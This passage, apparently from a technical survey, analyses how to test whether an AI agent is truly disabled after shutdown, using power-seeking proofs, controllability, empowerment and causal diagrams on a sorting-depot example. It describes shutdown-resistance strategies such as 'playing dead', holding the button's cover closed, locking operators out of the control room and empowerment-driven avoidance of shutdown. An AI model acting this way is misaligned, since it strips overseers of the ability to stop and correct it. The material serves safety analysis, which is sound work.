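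Tarsney also proves that some pairs of options can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which guarantees success instead of giving it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney expects the argument to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, since that would let them achieve almost anything they wanted.

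Defenders can also point to the range of results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as proven or measured in the settings where this is now possible: optimal policies, learned goals, and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. But the proofs for optimal policies and learned goals rely on the assumptions about rewards that Thorstad disputes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for such tendencies in language models, takes the reasonable middle position that the critiques do not refute the safety concern but change what its supporters need to show empirically.

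### Shutdown as a set of states

Designers who know an agent's reward function can work out whether the agent will shut down without counting the alternatives. They can then ask whether it would still shut down if the world differed slightly from their model. Evan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna study this question in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*.

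They define shutdown as entering a chosen set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave. This avoids the problem with the four end states, because the designers decide which endings count. For instance, the designers can include states where the agent has handed control to people and exclude any where it has left a successor running. Gunter and colleagues warn, however, that successors may be hard to quantify.

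A decision process is safe in their sense if every nearly optimal policy reaches the set within N steps on average. A policy is nearly optimal if its value is less than a small amount, ε, below that of the best policy. They prove that any sufficiently similar process is also safe, with N + 1 in place of N and ε/2 in place of ε. Two states are similar if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states with similar probabilities.

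The theorem requires that no state outside the safe set closely resemble a state inside it. Without this condition, an agent can "play dead". Suppose that a tiny change to the depot sends the agent to a state that looks just like off, except that the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of getting out. It will sit still for about a thousand steps on average and then go back to work. Gunter and colleagues show that, after an arbitrarily small change of this kind, nearly optimal policies may never reach the safe set at all. The reachability test would distinguish the two states because it counts any positive probability of escape, but someone watching the depot for a hundred steps probably couldn't tell them apart.

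Another theorem covers fixed policies, such as a language model that has finished training. Here the states include the model's internal representation of its input, and safety is the probability of eventually shutting down. The theorem bounds how far that probability can fall when the inputs differ slightly from those used in testing. But both theorems may cover changes too small for the results to be useful.

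Gunter and colleagues concede that eventual shutdown is a weak requirement. Any process meets it if it has a one-in-N chance of shutting down by accident at each step, since the average wait is then at most N steps. That is not reassuring if N is a million. The requirement also permits the temporary resistance mentioned earlier. An agent that holds the cover of the stop button closed for 900 steps and then switches itself off satisfies a limit of 1,000 steps.

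## Testing by controllability: where the agent can steer the system

Many of the things an agent might affect, such as speeds, temperatures and queues, vary continuously and are awkward to list as separate states. Control engineers have had a test for influence over such quantities since 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, set out the idea of controllability. The test applies to *linear systems*, which follow the rule

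x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

Here x(t) is a list of numbers describing the state at step t, and u(t) is the agent's input. The matrix A determines how the state would change without input, and B determines which parts of the state the input affects directly.

In the depot, let the first number be the speed of the belt and the second the weight of parcels in the loading bay. Both are measured relative to their normal levels, so (0, 0) represents an ordinary day.

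*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives the test by following the state from zero. After one step the state is Bu(0), and after two it is ABu(0) + Bu(1). After r steps it is a weighted sum of the columns of

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aʳ⁻¹B],

and the agent chooses the weights. The *rank* of this matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. If the state has n coordinates and the rank is n, the agent can take the system from zero to any state. Nothing new appears after Aⁿ⁻¹B, because each higher power of A is a weighted sum of lower ones.

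The starting state doesn't affect the rank. *Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998) shows that the states an agent can reach from x in a given time are the states it could reach from zero, shifted by wherever x would have drifted without input. This separates the agent's influence from change that would have happened anyway, which the simple reachability test doesn't do.

Engineers call a system uncontrollable if its controllability matrix lacks full rank. An agent in such a system may still be able to steer 999 of 1,000 coordinates, so "uncontrollable" does not mean "disabled". The agent's inputs do nothing only if the rank is 0, which happens only when B, the first block of the matrix, is zero.

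### Two agents with the same input

Suppose that two agents both have B = (1, 0), so their inputs act directly on the belt and never directly on the bay. The first agent works in a depot with

A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.8]].

At each step without input, the belt keeps 90% of any departure from its normal speed, and the bay keeps 80% of any departure from its normal weight. AB = (0.9, 0) points in the same direction as B, so the rank is 1, and this agent can steer the belt but not the bay.

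In the second agent's depot, a faster belt also fills the bay:

A = [[0.9, 0], [0.5, 0.8]].

Now AB = (0.9, 0.5), which points in a new direction, so the rank is 2. One input can steer both coordinates over two steps. To add one unit to the bay and leave the belt at its normal speed, the agent enters 2 and then −1.8. The state goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 1).

The system won't stay at (0, 1), because the bay loses a fifth of its extra weight at every step. To hold the bay at 1, the agent must keep the belt 0.4 above its normal speed, with an input of 0.04 per step. Full rank guarantees that an agent can reach any state, but not that it can stay there, which matters if the agent earns reward at each step.

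### When only part of the state matters

If the outcome variable is the weight in the bay, then the outcome is y = Cx, where C = (0, 1) picks out the second coordinate of x. Sontag calls a system *output controllable* if the agent can bring y to any value, which requires the matrix [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] to have as many independent rows as y has coordinates. To show that an agent is disabled with respect to y, we again need the matrix to have rank 0, meaning every entry is zero.

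For the first agent the entries are 0 and 0, so it is disabled with respect to the bay even though it still controls the belt. For the second agent they are 0 and 0.5, so it is not disabled with respect to the bay. A tester who looked only one step ahead would find a zero for both agents and wrongly conclude that both were disabled. In a linear model, looking n steps ahead is always enough for a yes-or-no verdict.

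*Finding Conditions for Target Controllability under Christmas Trees* (2025) studies the case where the outcome consists of individual coordinates. That can be too narrow for our purposes, as an example from Kalman's 1960 paper shows. Adapted to a depot, the example has one input driving two identical belts, with A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.9]] and B = (1, 1). The agent can change the speed of either belt, but it always changes both by the same amount, so it cannot influence the difference between their speeds. If the operators care only about keeping the belts in step, the agent is disabled with respect to that outcome.

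Linear systems also avoid the problem of the agent that could reverse a coin flip, because an input adds the same amount to the later state whatever else is happening, including random disturbances. So if no fixed sequence of inputs affects y, no policy that reacts to observations can affect it either.

But most real systems are only roughly linear. Engineers usually use a linear approximation near a normal operating point, and this approximation can have B = 0 even when the real system responds to its inputs. For example, in x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)³, the cube has zero slope at u = 0, so the linear approximation there has B = 0, yet an input of 2 adds 8 to the state. Sontag gives a similar example, in which the linear test fails although the agent can steer the system to every nearby state. In both cases, a tester who relied on the approximation would wrongly conclude that the agent was disabled.

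### Going to zero without any help

Kalman originally defined a state as controllable if some input could bring it to zero in finite time, which differs from the definition above. His definition suits an engineer who wants to return an aircraft to level flight, but it is a poor test of influence because the state may go to zero by itself.

Let A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = 0. Any state (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, 0) after one step and (0, 0) after two. This could describe a pair of chutes, where at each step the contents of the upper chute slide into the lower one and the contents of the lower one slide out of the door. Every state is controllable to zero, even though the agent has no influence. If the chutes jam, so that A leaves every state unchanged, only the zero state is controllable to zero, although the agent's influence is the same as before.

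In later lectures, Kalman called controllability to zero and reachability from zero "entirely different concepts". In discrete time, every state that the agent can reach from zero is also controllable to zero. The converse always holds if A is invertible, meaning that the present state determines the previous one when there is no input. The 1960 paper assumed this, so the two concepts coincide there. The assumption fails for the chutes because an empty depot could have been full two steps earlier.

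Even when A is invertible, the two ideas differ again when the inputs are bounded. Suppose x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with inputs between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the agent can push the state as far away as it likes. But once the state has passed 1, it keeps growing even under the strongest opposing input, so the agent can't bring it back. At 3, for example, the lowest value it can reach next is 5.

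### How much effort steering takes

An exact test for rank 0 is hard to use on a real machine. Estimates of B from measurements will contain small non-zero numbers even if the true values are zero. Rounding errors cause a similar problem in computing, and Sontag concludes that in practice one can't decide controllability precisely. A more useful test is how much the agent could change the system with a given amount of effort.

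The usual measure of effort is the sum of the squared inputs, and the *controllability Gramian* converts it into distance. Over T steps, the Gramian is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᵀ⁻¹B)(Aᵀ⁻¹B)ᵀ,

where the raised T after a bracket or a B turns a column into a row, and the exponent in the last term is the number T − 1. If W is invertible, the least effort that takes the system from zero to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x.

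For the second agent over two steps, W = [[1.81, 0.45], [0.45, 0.25]], and reaching (0, 1) takes an effort of 7.24, which matches the inputs found earlier (2² + 1.8² = 7.24). If only the bay matters, and not the belt's final speed, a single input of 2 is enough, for an effort of 4. With ten steps, the effort falls to about 0.08. A test over a short horizon can therefore greatly overstate how hard it is for an agent to have an effect.

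*Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) explains that the states an agent can reach with a given effort form an ellipsoid. The *eigenvalues* of W set the lengths of its axes, and moving one unit along an axis takes an effort of one divided by that axis's eigenvalue. To decide whether an agent is disabled, operators need the largest eigenvalue, which describes the direction in which steering is easiest. Engineers often report the smallest, which describes the hardest direction. Over two steps, the second agent needs an effort of 7.7 to move one unit in its hardest direction but only 0.5 in its easiest, and it may be able to do plenty of harm by moving in the easiest direction.

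A system can be controllable in principle but take far more power to steer than the agent has. *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain* (2019) reports that mathematical models of brain networks are controllable from any single region, but that some changes would take huge amounts of energy. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) gives a family of networks in which one node can steer all n nodes, but the effort for the hardest direction is 4ⁿ⁻¹. The same formula applies to a row of belts if each passes on half of its signal to the next, so the effort is about 262,000 with ten belts and about 275 billion with twenty.

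Suppose the second agent's link between belt and bay is weakened from 0.5 to 0.001, and its inputs are limited to between −1 and 1. The rank is still 2, but the agent can never shift the bay by more than 0.05 from where it would otherwise be, because the bay keeps returning to normal. If the operators can tolerate a change of 0.1, this agent is, for practical purposes, disabled with respect to the bay.

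Now suppose the bay doesn't return to normal, so that the 0.8 in A becomes 1. The same weak agent can shift the weight by a full unit in about 110 steps, and by any amount if it keeps going. Sontag proves more generally that, in continuous time, limited inputs can take a system from zero to any state only if the system is controllable and no part of it settles back to normal when left alone. Operators should therefore worry most about small influences on things that don't recover, such as a bank balance or a stock of chemicals.

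Squared inputs are a sensible measure of effort for a motor but a less convincing one for software, because an agent that types commands can usually enter 1,000 as easily as 1. The power limit may not be fixed either, if the agent can persuade someone to raise it. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, combine a linear approximation with a power limit to calculate empowerment, which measures influence in bits.

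### Events that the agent can't prevent

"Controllable" has another meaning in the theory of *discrete-event systems*, which describes a factory or network by the order in which things happen in it. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) calls an event controllable if the controller can prevent it. Starting a machine is typically controllable, while a breakdown is not. The controller, or *supervisor*, decides which controllable events to allow next based on what has happened so far, but it can't force an event to happen. Confusingly, the paper calls a prevented event "disabled".

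Pressing the off switch seems to be a clear example of an uncontrollable event, and Eclipse's *Event controllability*, a documentation page for software that designs such supervisors, uses a pushed button as its typical example. But the page also explains that a supervisor can sometimes prevent an uncontrollable event indirectly. For example, it can't stop a sensor from reacting when a moving part reaches the end of its track, but it can stop the motor before the part gets there.

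Ramadge and Wonham give an exact condition for what a supervisor can enforce. Suppose every initial segment of a permitted history is also permitted. A supervisor can then enforce exactly this set of histories if and only if any uncontrollable event that could follow a permitted history produces another permitted history.

We can use this condition to check whether the sorting agent could ensure that nobody ever presses its button. If the button is in the main hall, an operator could press it before anything else happens. The agent's rule permits the empty history but not the press that could follow it, so the condition fails and the agent can't enforce the rule. If the button is instead in a control room whose door the agent can lock, the operator's entry is a controllable event, and a press is possible only after an entry. The agent can then permit only the histories in which nobody enters,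 which ensures that nobody presses the button without the agent ever interfering with the button itself.

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate their theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze where a supervisor can shut every door but one. The supervisor keeps the animals apart by confining one while the other roams. The door that can't be shut doesn't matter, because it never leads to a room where the two could meet. An agent could deal with an off switch similarly, by arranging for the operators to be elsewhere whenever the switch is exposed.

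To rule this out, a press must remain possible in every situation the agent could bring about. Even that isn't enough if the agent can make a press very unlikely, because the theory contains no probabilities.

The theory also gives a test for whether the agent is disabled after the press. The agent is disabled in this sense if every event that can still occur is uncontrollable, because all supervisors then produce the same set of possible histories. DRIFTING passes because only chance moves the belt. CONFINED fails because the agent can still refrain from switching the lamp.

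### What the agent loses with its control

For the two linear agents described earlier, we assume that pressing the button sets B to zero and changes nothing else. Each agent starts at (0, 0), can choose inputs between −1 and 1, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Its reward at each step equals one of the two coordinates. If the inputs affect that coordinate, the best policy is to enter 1 at every step. After a press, the state stays at zero and the agent earns no reward, so the shutdown incentive equals the value of staying on.

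| Agent | Reward is the belt's extra speed | Reward is the bay's extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| First (belt doesn't affect bay) | 47.4 | 0 |
| Second (belt fills bay) | 47.4 | 76.1 |

The press takes the same input away from both agents, but the first loses only its control of the belt, so it has no reason to resist if its reward comes from the bay. Losing control gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown only if its reward depends on something it could steer before. With the weak link of 0.001, the second agent's incentive from the bay falls from 76.1 to about 0.15. The rank is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how strong the incentive is.

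A result in Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) leads to the same conclusion. The relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs depends only on the part of the system that is both controllable (inputs can steer it) and observable (outputs reveal it). If we treat the reward as the output, only this part affects what an agent gains from its inputs. Operators may still care about the rest, as with the forgotten forklift.

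An agent can also lose control of something its reward depends on without being worse off. Suppose the second agent's reward is highest when the bay is at its normal weight. If the bay is already at that weight and nothing will disturb it, the agent never needs to steer it, so its shutdown incentive is zero. If random deliveries keep changing the weight, the agent benefits from being able to correct it, so the incentive becomes positive.

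A press may change A as well as B. Suppose the first agent's reward is the bay's extra weight, currently 1, and the press also opens a second exit, so that the bay keeps only 50% of its extra weight per step instead of 80%. Staying on is worth 3.57 and being disabled is worth 1.82, so the agent gains 1.75 by avoiding the press, even though it could never steer the bay.

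## Testing by information flow: how much difference the actions could make

A reachable set includes every possible state, however unlikely, and the rank of a controllability matrix does not depend on how far the agent can steer. Information theory accounts for both likelihood and how far the agent can steer by measuring influence as how much an observer could learn about the agent's actions from what happens afterwards. The unit is the *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

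The calculation starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a variable Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses heads is nearly always right.

The *mutual information* between the agent's action A and an outcome Y is the average amount by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about Y:

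I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

Suppose the agent in CONFINED tosses a fair coin to decide whether to light its lamp. An observer who doesn't know which action the agent took has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Learning the action removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the action and the lamp is 1 bit. In DRIFTING, learning the action doesn't reduce the observer's uncertainty about the belt, so the mutual information is 0.

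This is still a poor measure of influence, because it depends on the agent's habits. If the agent lights the lamp 99% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.08 bits, even though the switch works just as well. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish causes from effects. If an agent lights its lamp whenever a lorry pulls up, its actions share information with the lorry's arrivals but have no influence on them.

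*Channel capacity* solves both problems. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce, when the actions are set by intervention:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; Y).

The term comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which A is the signal someone sends and Y is the signal that arrives. The lamp's capacity is 1 bit, regardless of how the agent usually acts.

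### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) applied this idea to agents in *Empowerment*. They defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to its sensor readings afterwards. They were looking for a general drive that could explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, and they proposed that each of these brings more options.

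In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). FROZEN allows one reading, so it scores 0 bits. CONFINED allows two, lit or dark, so it scores 1 bit. DRIFTING involves chance, but it scores 0 because every action gives the same even odds. SUCCESSOR scores 0 because the program sorts the parcels in the same way whatever the agent does. BACKED UP scores 0 if the agent's sensors show only the bins, and 1 bit per parcel if they also show which machine did the sorting.

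The score depends on when the sensors take readings. If the agent in CONFINED switches its lamp for ten steps and looks only at the end, it still scores 1 bit. If it records the lamp at every step, it can produce 1,024 different records, so it scores 10 bits.

Zero empowerment means that every action gives the same distribution over the agent's later observations. This is the earlier definition of disabled, with those observations as the outcome variable. But most calculations assume that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance, so they can miss the agent that sees a coin flip and can choose to reverse it. That agent scores 0 if the calculation averages over the coin and 1 bit if it treats heads and tails as separate situations. *Closed-loop* calculations, which let each action depend on what the agent has seen so far, also avoid the mistake.

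### Why the maximum matters

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks among them uniformly, the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, or about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two states. A tester who tried actions at random would conclude that this agent had almost no influence.

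The *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* is the standard way to find the maximum. It starts with equal probabilities and measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It then raises the probability of the actions that differ most, and repeats. In this example one round is enough, raising the odd action's probability from 1% to 50% and leaving the other 99 to share the rest.

Random testing can get worse over longer periods. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, an agent has two actions with different results, but many sequences of actions end in an absorbing state. They express the scores as an effective number of choices. Over one step, both uniform choice and the maximum give 2. Over five steps, the maximum is still 2, but uniform choice gives 1.14 because many of the 32 sequences end in the same place. The absorbing state scores 1, meaning no choice, over every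 period.

The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of time steps. An agent with five actions has nearly ten million possible sequences of ten actions, and the computation in each round of the algorithm grows with the square of that number.

### Measuring influence under one way of acting

Choosing one way of acting and skipping the search takes less computation. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) makes every action equally likely and defines *causal action influence* as the mutual information between an agent's action and the next state of one particular object, given the current situation. For a robot arm, the influence on a cube is zero when the cube is out of reach and positive when the arm could touch it.

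This measure covers one object at a time, so it suits a chosen outcome variable better than a single score for the whole world would. Seitzer and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that picks up and places an object. It detected the moments when the arm could affect the object with an average precision of 0.96, compared with 0.77 for a method based on contacts. However, it measures influence only one step ahead, so it would miss the agent that fills the loading bay by first speeding up the belt.

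Seitzer and colleagues also prove that testers don't need the maximum to tell whether actions have any influence. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is enough. In the example with 100 actions, 0.08 bits and 1 bit are both above zero, so either one shows influence. The maximum matters once testers allow a tolerance, as they must with real measurements.

An agent's actual behaviour is a much less reliable guide, because the agent may never take some of its actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes *effective empowerment* as an indicator of how capable such agents are. This is the average mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that, under measures of this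 kind, an agent that pursues a given goal without any randomness generates no information, because its actions don't vary once the situation is known. A sorting agent that puts every parcel in the right bin therefore scores zero, the same as an agent that can't move.

*Active Inference* (2026) makes the related point that an agent's available range of actions and its empowerment both shrink once it starts optimizing for something. That is sensible to measure when predicting what the agent is likely to do, but whether the agent is disabled depends on what it could do.

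### Influence the agent can't see

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately left out of empowerment any influence that the agent can't perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to your empowerment. The choice makes sense for a theory of what drives animals, because animals can respond only to what they can sense.

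This is a serious flaw for operators. Suppose the sorting agent can still send commands to the forklift but has no camera. It could drive the forklift through a wall, but its empowerment would be zero because its readings would not change. The test would count any robot as disabled once its sensors were unplugged, even if all its motors still ran.

The solution is to measure capacity from the agent's actions to the outcome variable the operators chose. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* similarly uses the underlying state of the environment instead of the agent's observations, to capture the agent's true influence. The operators then need good sensors of their own, because the estimate can't include effects that nobody records.

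### Bits don't measure stakes

Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take an action that triggers some event with probability 0.01. The capacity from the agent's choice to the event is about 0.005 bits. If the event is worth 1,000 to the agent, the action is worth 10, as much as staying on forever in our depot. The lamp in CONFINED carries nearly 190 times as much information but is worth nothing to the agent.

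No threshold above zero is safe by itself, however low. If the event is a hundred times rarer and a hundred times more valuable, the action is still worth 10, but the capacity falls to about 0.00005 bits.

A threshold does limit how much the agent's actions can change probabilities, though. If the capacity from actions to an outcome is C bits, switching from one action to another can't change the probability of any event in that outcome by more than about 1.18 × √C. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates information to total variation distance. A capacity below 0.00007 bits therefore guarantees that no event's probability can change by more than one percentage point. Operators who also know the maximum stakes can calculate a limit on what the agent could gain or destroy. If the stakes are 1,000, for example, a change of one percentage point can still change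 the expected value by 10.

Large scores can also be misleading. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces that a robot could offer a person who has one of four goals. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second interface lets the person achieve whichever goal they have, but allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would offer the first interface.

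In another of their examples, an interface gives a person what they want 90% of the time. Swapping its two outputs means the person never gets what they want, but an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal, the same as before. An agent could lose everything it cares about through such a swap without any loss of information flow, so its incentive to avoid shutdown can't depend only on the number of bits.

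However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent can't be good at achieving many different goals without a channel that carries information about which one it is pursuing. For example, if no two of four goals can be achieved together, an agent with zero capacity will achieve the one it is pursuing at most a quarter of the time on average. Such an agent can still do very well if it has only one goal and something else happens to achieve it, as the backup controller does for the sorting agent.

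### Continuous systems and groups of agents

With perfect sensors, an agent that can set a belt to any exact speed could send an unlimited amount of information, by encoding a message in the decimal places. Jung and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise. The fast method that Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) build on in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* also treats the system as roughly linear and limits the effort the agent can spend. If each unit of input moves the outcome by g, the capacity is

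½ log₂(1 + g²P/N),

where P is the average squared input and N is the variance of the noise. When there are several directions to steer in, an algorithm called *water-filling* divides the effort among them, favouring those where the inputs stand out most from the noise. The sensitivities it uses are the same ones that make up the Gramian.

The noise level can change the score a lot. The second of the two linear agents described earlier can move the weight in the loading bay by 0.5 in two steps for each unit of input. With P = 1, its capacity is 0.16 bits if the noise has a variance of 1, and 2.35 bits if the variance is 0.01. The agent's effect on the bay is the same in both cases. Anyone who quotes a score in bits for a physical machine should also say how precise the sensors are.

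Earlier versions of this method linearize the system around the path it would take with no input. That fails for the system with the cubed input, which seems not to respond at all when the input is near zero. Chung and colleagues instead linearize around a planned sequence of inputs and search for the sequence that gives the highest empowerment. The cube has a slope of 12 at an input of 2, so this search can find influence that the older method misses. Chung and colleagues used their method to control a simulated one-legged hopper that had fallen over. Without any instruction to stand, the hopper got up and settled into a crouch, where it had more control than when standing straight.

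In a group, one agent's influence depends on what the others do. Shah and colleagues treat other agents' actions as noise and let each agent adjust until none can improve its own score alone. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two motorized pendulums. When one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and hold the other down. When the stronger pendulum instead maximizes the weaker one's empowerment, the weaker one can get upright with less torque than it would need by itself.

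This matters for shutdown because an agent can score low only because another agent is blocking it. The weaker pendulum's motor still works, and the pendulum regains its influence as soon as its neighbour helps. Operators who rely on one system to suppress another should therefore repeat the test for the case where the first system stops, or helps the second instead.

Similar effects occur in larger groups. Shah and colleagues simulated 125 agents that tend to line up with their neighbours, as birds in a flock do. As the flock aligned, each agent lost control over its own direction. When every agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions and the agents kept much more of that control.

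### When empowerment is the agent's own goal

Empowerment can be an agent's objective as well as a measure. An agent that tries to maximize it has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever else is true of the world, as long as it has some influence it can sense. Capacity can't be negative, and it is zero when the agent is disabled with respect to its own observations, so that is the worst condition such an agent can be in.

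Suppose the sorting agent's reward at each step is its empowerment in bits. While it is on, it can send a parcel left, send it right or leave it, which makes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per step and a total value of 15.8. FROZEN, DRIFTING and SUCCESSOR are all worth 0, so the shutdown incentive in each is 15.8. CONFINED is worth 10, because the agent values the lamp for the choice it offers, so the incentive is only 5.8. The difference from the original agent, which wants parcels sorted, is largest in SUCCESSOR. The original agent loses only 2 by handing over to its program, while this one loses all 15.8 because the program's influence doesn't count as the agent's own.

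Salge and Polani (2017) welcome this result in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Under the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, a robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying people. Maximizing empowerment produces similar self-protection without anyone having to define harm or death. In one of their simulations, a safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever a person comes too close. The robot's empowerment is zero inside that distance, so a robot that seeks empowerment will keep away from people, without needing to touch the safety mechanism.

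They also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game where the human player could shoot it. The companion assumed the player was equally likely to take any action, so it avoided the line of fire and tended to stay away from the player. The designers reduced this behavior by having the companion assume the player would never kill it. This fix is reasonable for a game but risky for shutdown, because it works only while the agent believes its operators won't turn it off.

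An agent may also change its surroundings to protect its influence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) reports that an agent driven by empowerment, placed in a block world inspired by Minecraft, dealt with hazards in ways that secured its survival and made more of the world accessible to it. Developers may build in this kind of motivation before an agent has any task. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) proposes empowerment as a pre-training signal. Before anyone relies on a stop button, it would be worth checking whether the resulting habits survive later training.

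Salge and Polani also argue against relying on kill switches because stopping can do harm when a robot is needed to act, as in the earlier example of a system that runs an electricity network. This argument doesn't justify the self-preservation that empowerment produces, because a robot maximizing its own empowerment avoids being turned off just as much when nobody needs it to act.

They offset this by having the robot also value the person's empowerment and *transfer empowerment*, the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high where the person can affect what happens to the robot. In the simulation with the safety mechanism, transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot by stepping forward or leave it running by stepping back. The robot's own empowerment starts to drop in the same ring,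 so where the robot goes depends on how much weight its designers give to each.

The useless switchboard is also a problem for valuing the person's empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores both whether people can reach their goals and the limits of their rationality. Transfer empowerment rewards the robot for staying where a person could stop it, but it also gives the robot a reason to avoid being stopped, because once the robot is off, the person's movements no longer affect where it goes.

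## Testing with causal diagrams

A score in bits measures how much influence an agent's actions could have, but not how they would have it. The sorting agent could keep the right bin filling by moving parcels or by covering the stop button so nobody can press it. Operators welcome the first kind of influence but fear the second. *Causal diagrams* distinguish the two by showing each variable as a node, with an arrow from one node to another if the first directly affects the second.

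A *causal influence diagram* adapts this to an agent with a goal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use three kinds of node:

- **Decision nodes** are the agent's choices, such as whether to cover the button.
- **Utility nodes** are the numbers whose total the agent tries to maximize.
- **Chance nodes** are everything else, such as whether somebody presses the button.

An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent can see that variable when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so a diagram of a depot that sorts parcels all day needs new nodes for every step.

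The diagram shows only which variables affect which. To calculate anything, we also need a rule for each chance and utility node, which determines the node's value from random noise and the nodes with arrows into it. The agent's policy supplies the rule for each decision. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the rule for X with the constant x.

The diagram also shows when an influence began, because every decision has its own node. In SUCCESSOR, the agent decides before the press to start the program. A path of arrows runs from that decision through the program to the bins, but no path runs to the bins from any command the agent issues after the press.

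### Path, intervention and actual cause

"Does the agent's action make a difference?" can mean at least three things, and BACKED UP gives them different answers. Let A be 1 if the agent sorts the parcel and 0 if it leaves it. Let B be 1 if the second controller sorts the parcel, and Y be 1 if the parcel reaches the right bin. The rules are

B = 1 − A and Y = max(A, B).

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) analyze a murder with the same structure. An assassin poisons a drink, and a backup assassin would have poisoned it if the first had not.

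We can first check whether a path runs from the action, A, to the outcome, Y. This diagram has two, one direct and one through B.

We can also ask whether intervening on the action changes the outcome. It doesn't, as the first two rows of this table show:

| Intervention | Agent sorts (A) | Second controller sorts (B) | Right bin (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(A = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
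| do(A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last possibility is to ask whether the action was an *actual cause* of what happened on a particular occasion. Courts often use the *but-for* test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The agent's action fails this test, since the parcel would have reached the bin anyway. Yet if the agent picked up the parcel and dropped it in the bin, it seems wrong to say the agent had nothing to do with the parcel being there.

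Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2001) offered a definition that handles such cases, and Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) simplified it. In the simplified version, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if both happened and changing X to some other value would have changed Y, where we may hold some of the other variables at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary, so that dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing doesn't count as a cause of a forest fire.

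When the agent sorts the parcel, the second controller does nothing, so B's actual value is 0. If we hold B at 0 and change A to 0, the parcel stays where it is, as in the last row of the table. The agent's sorting was therefore an actual cause of the parcel reaching the bin. If the agent leaves the parcel instead, the second controller's action is the cause. The agent's inaction is not a cause, because the parcel would also have reached the bin if the agent had sorted it.

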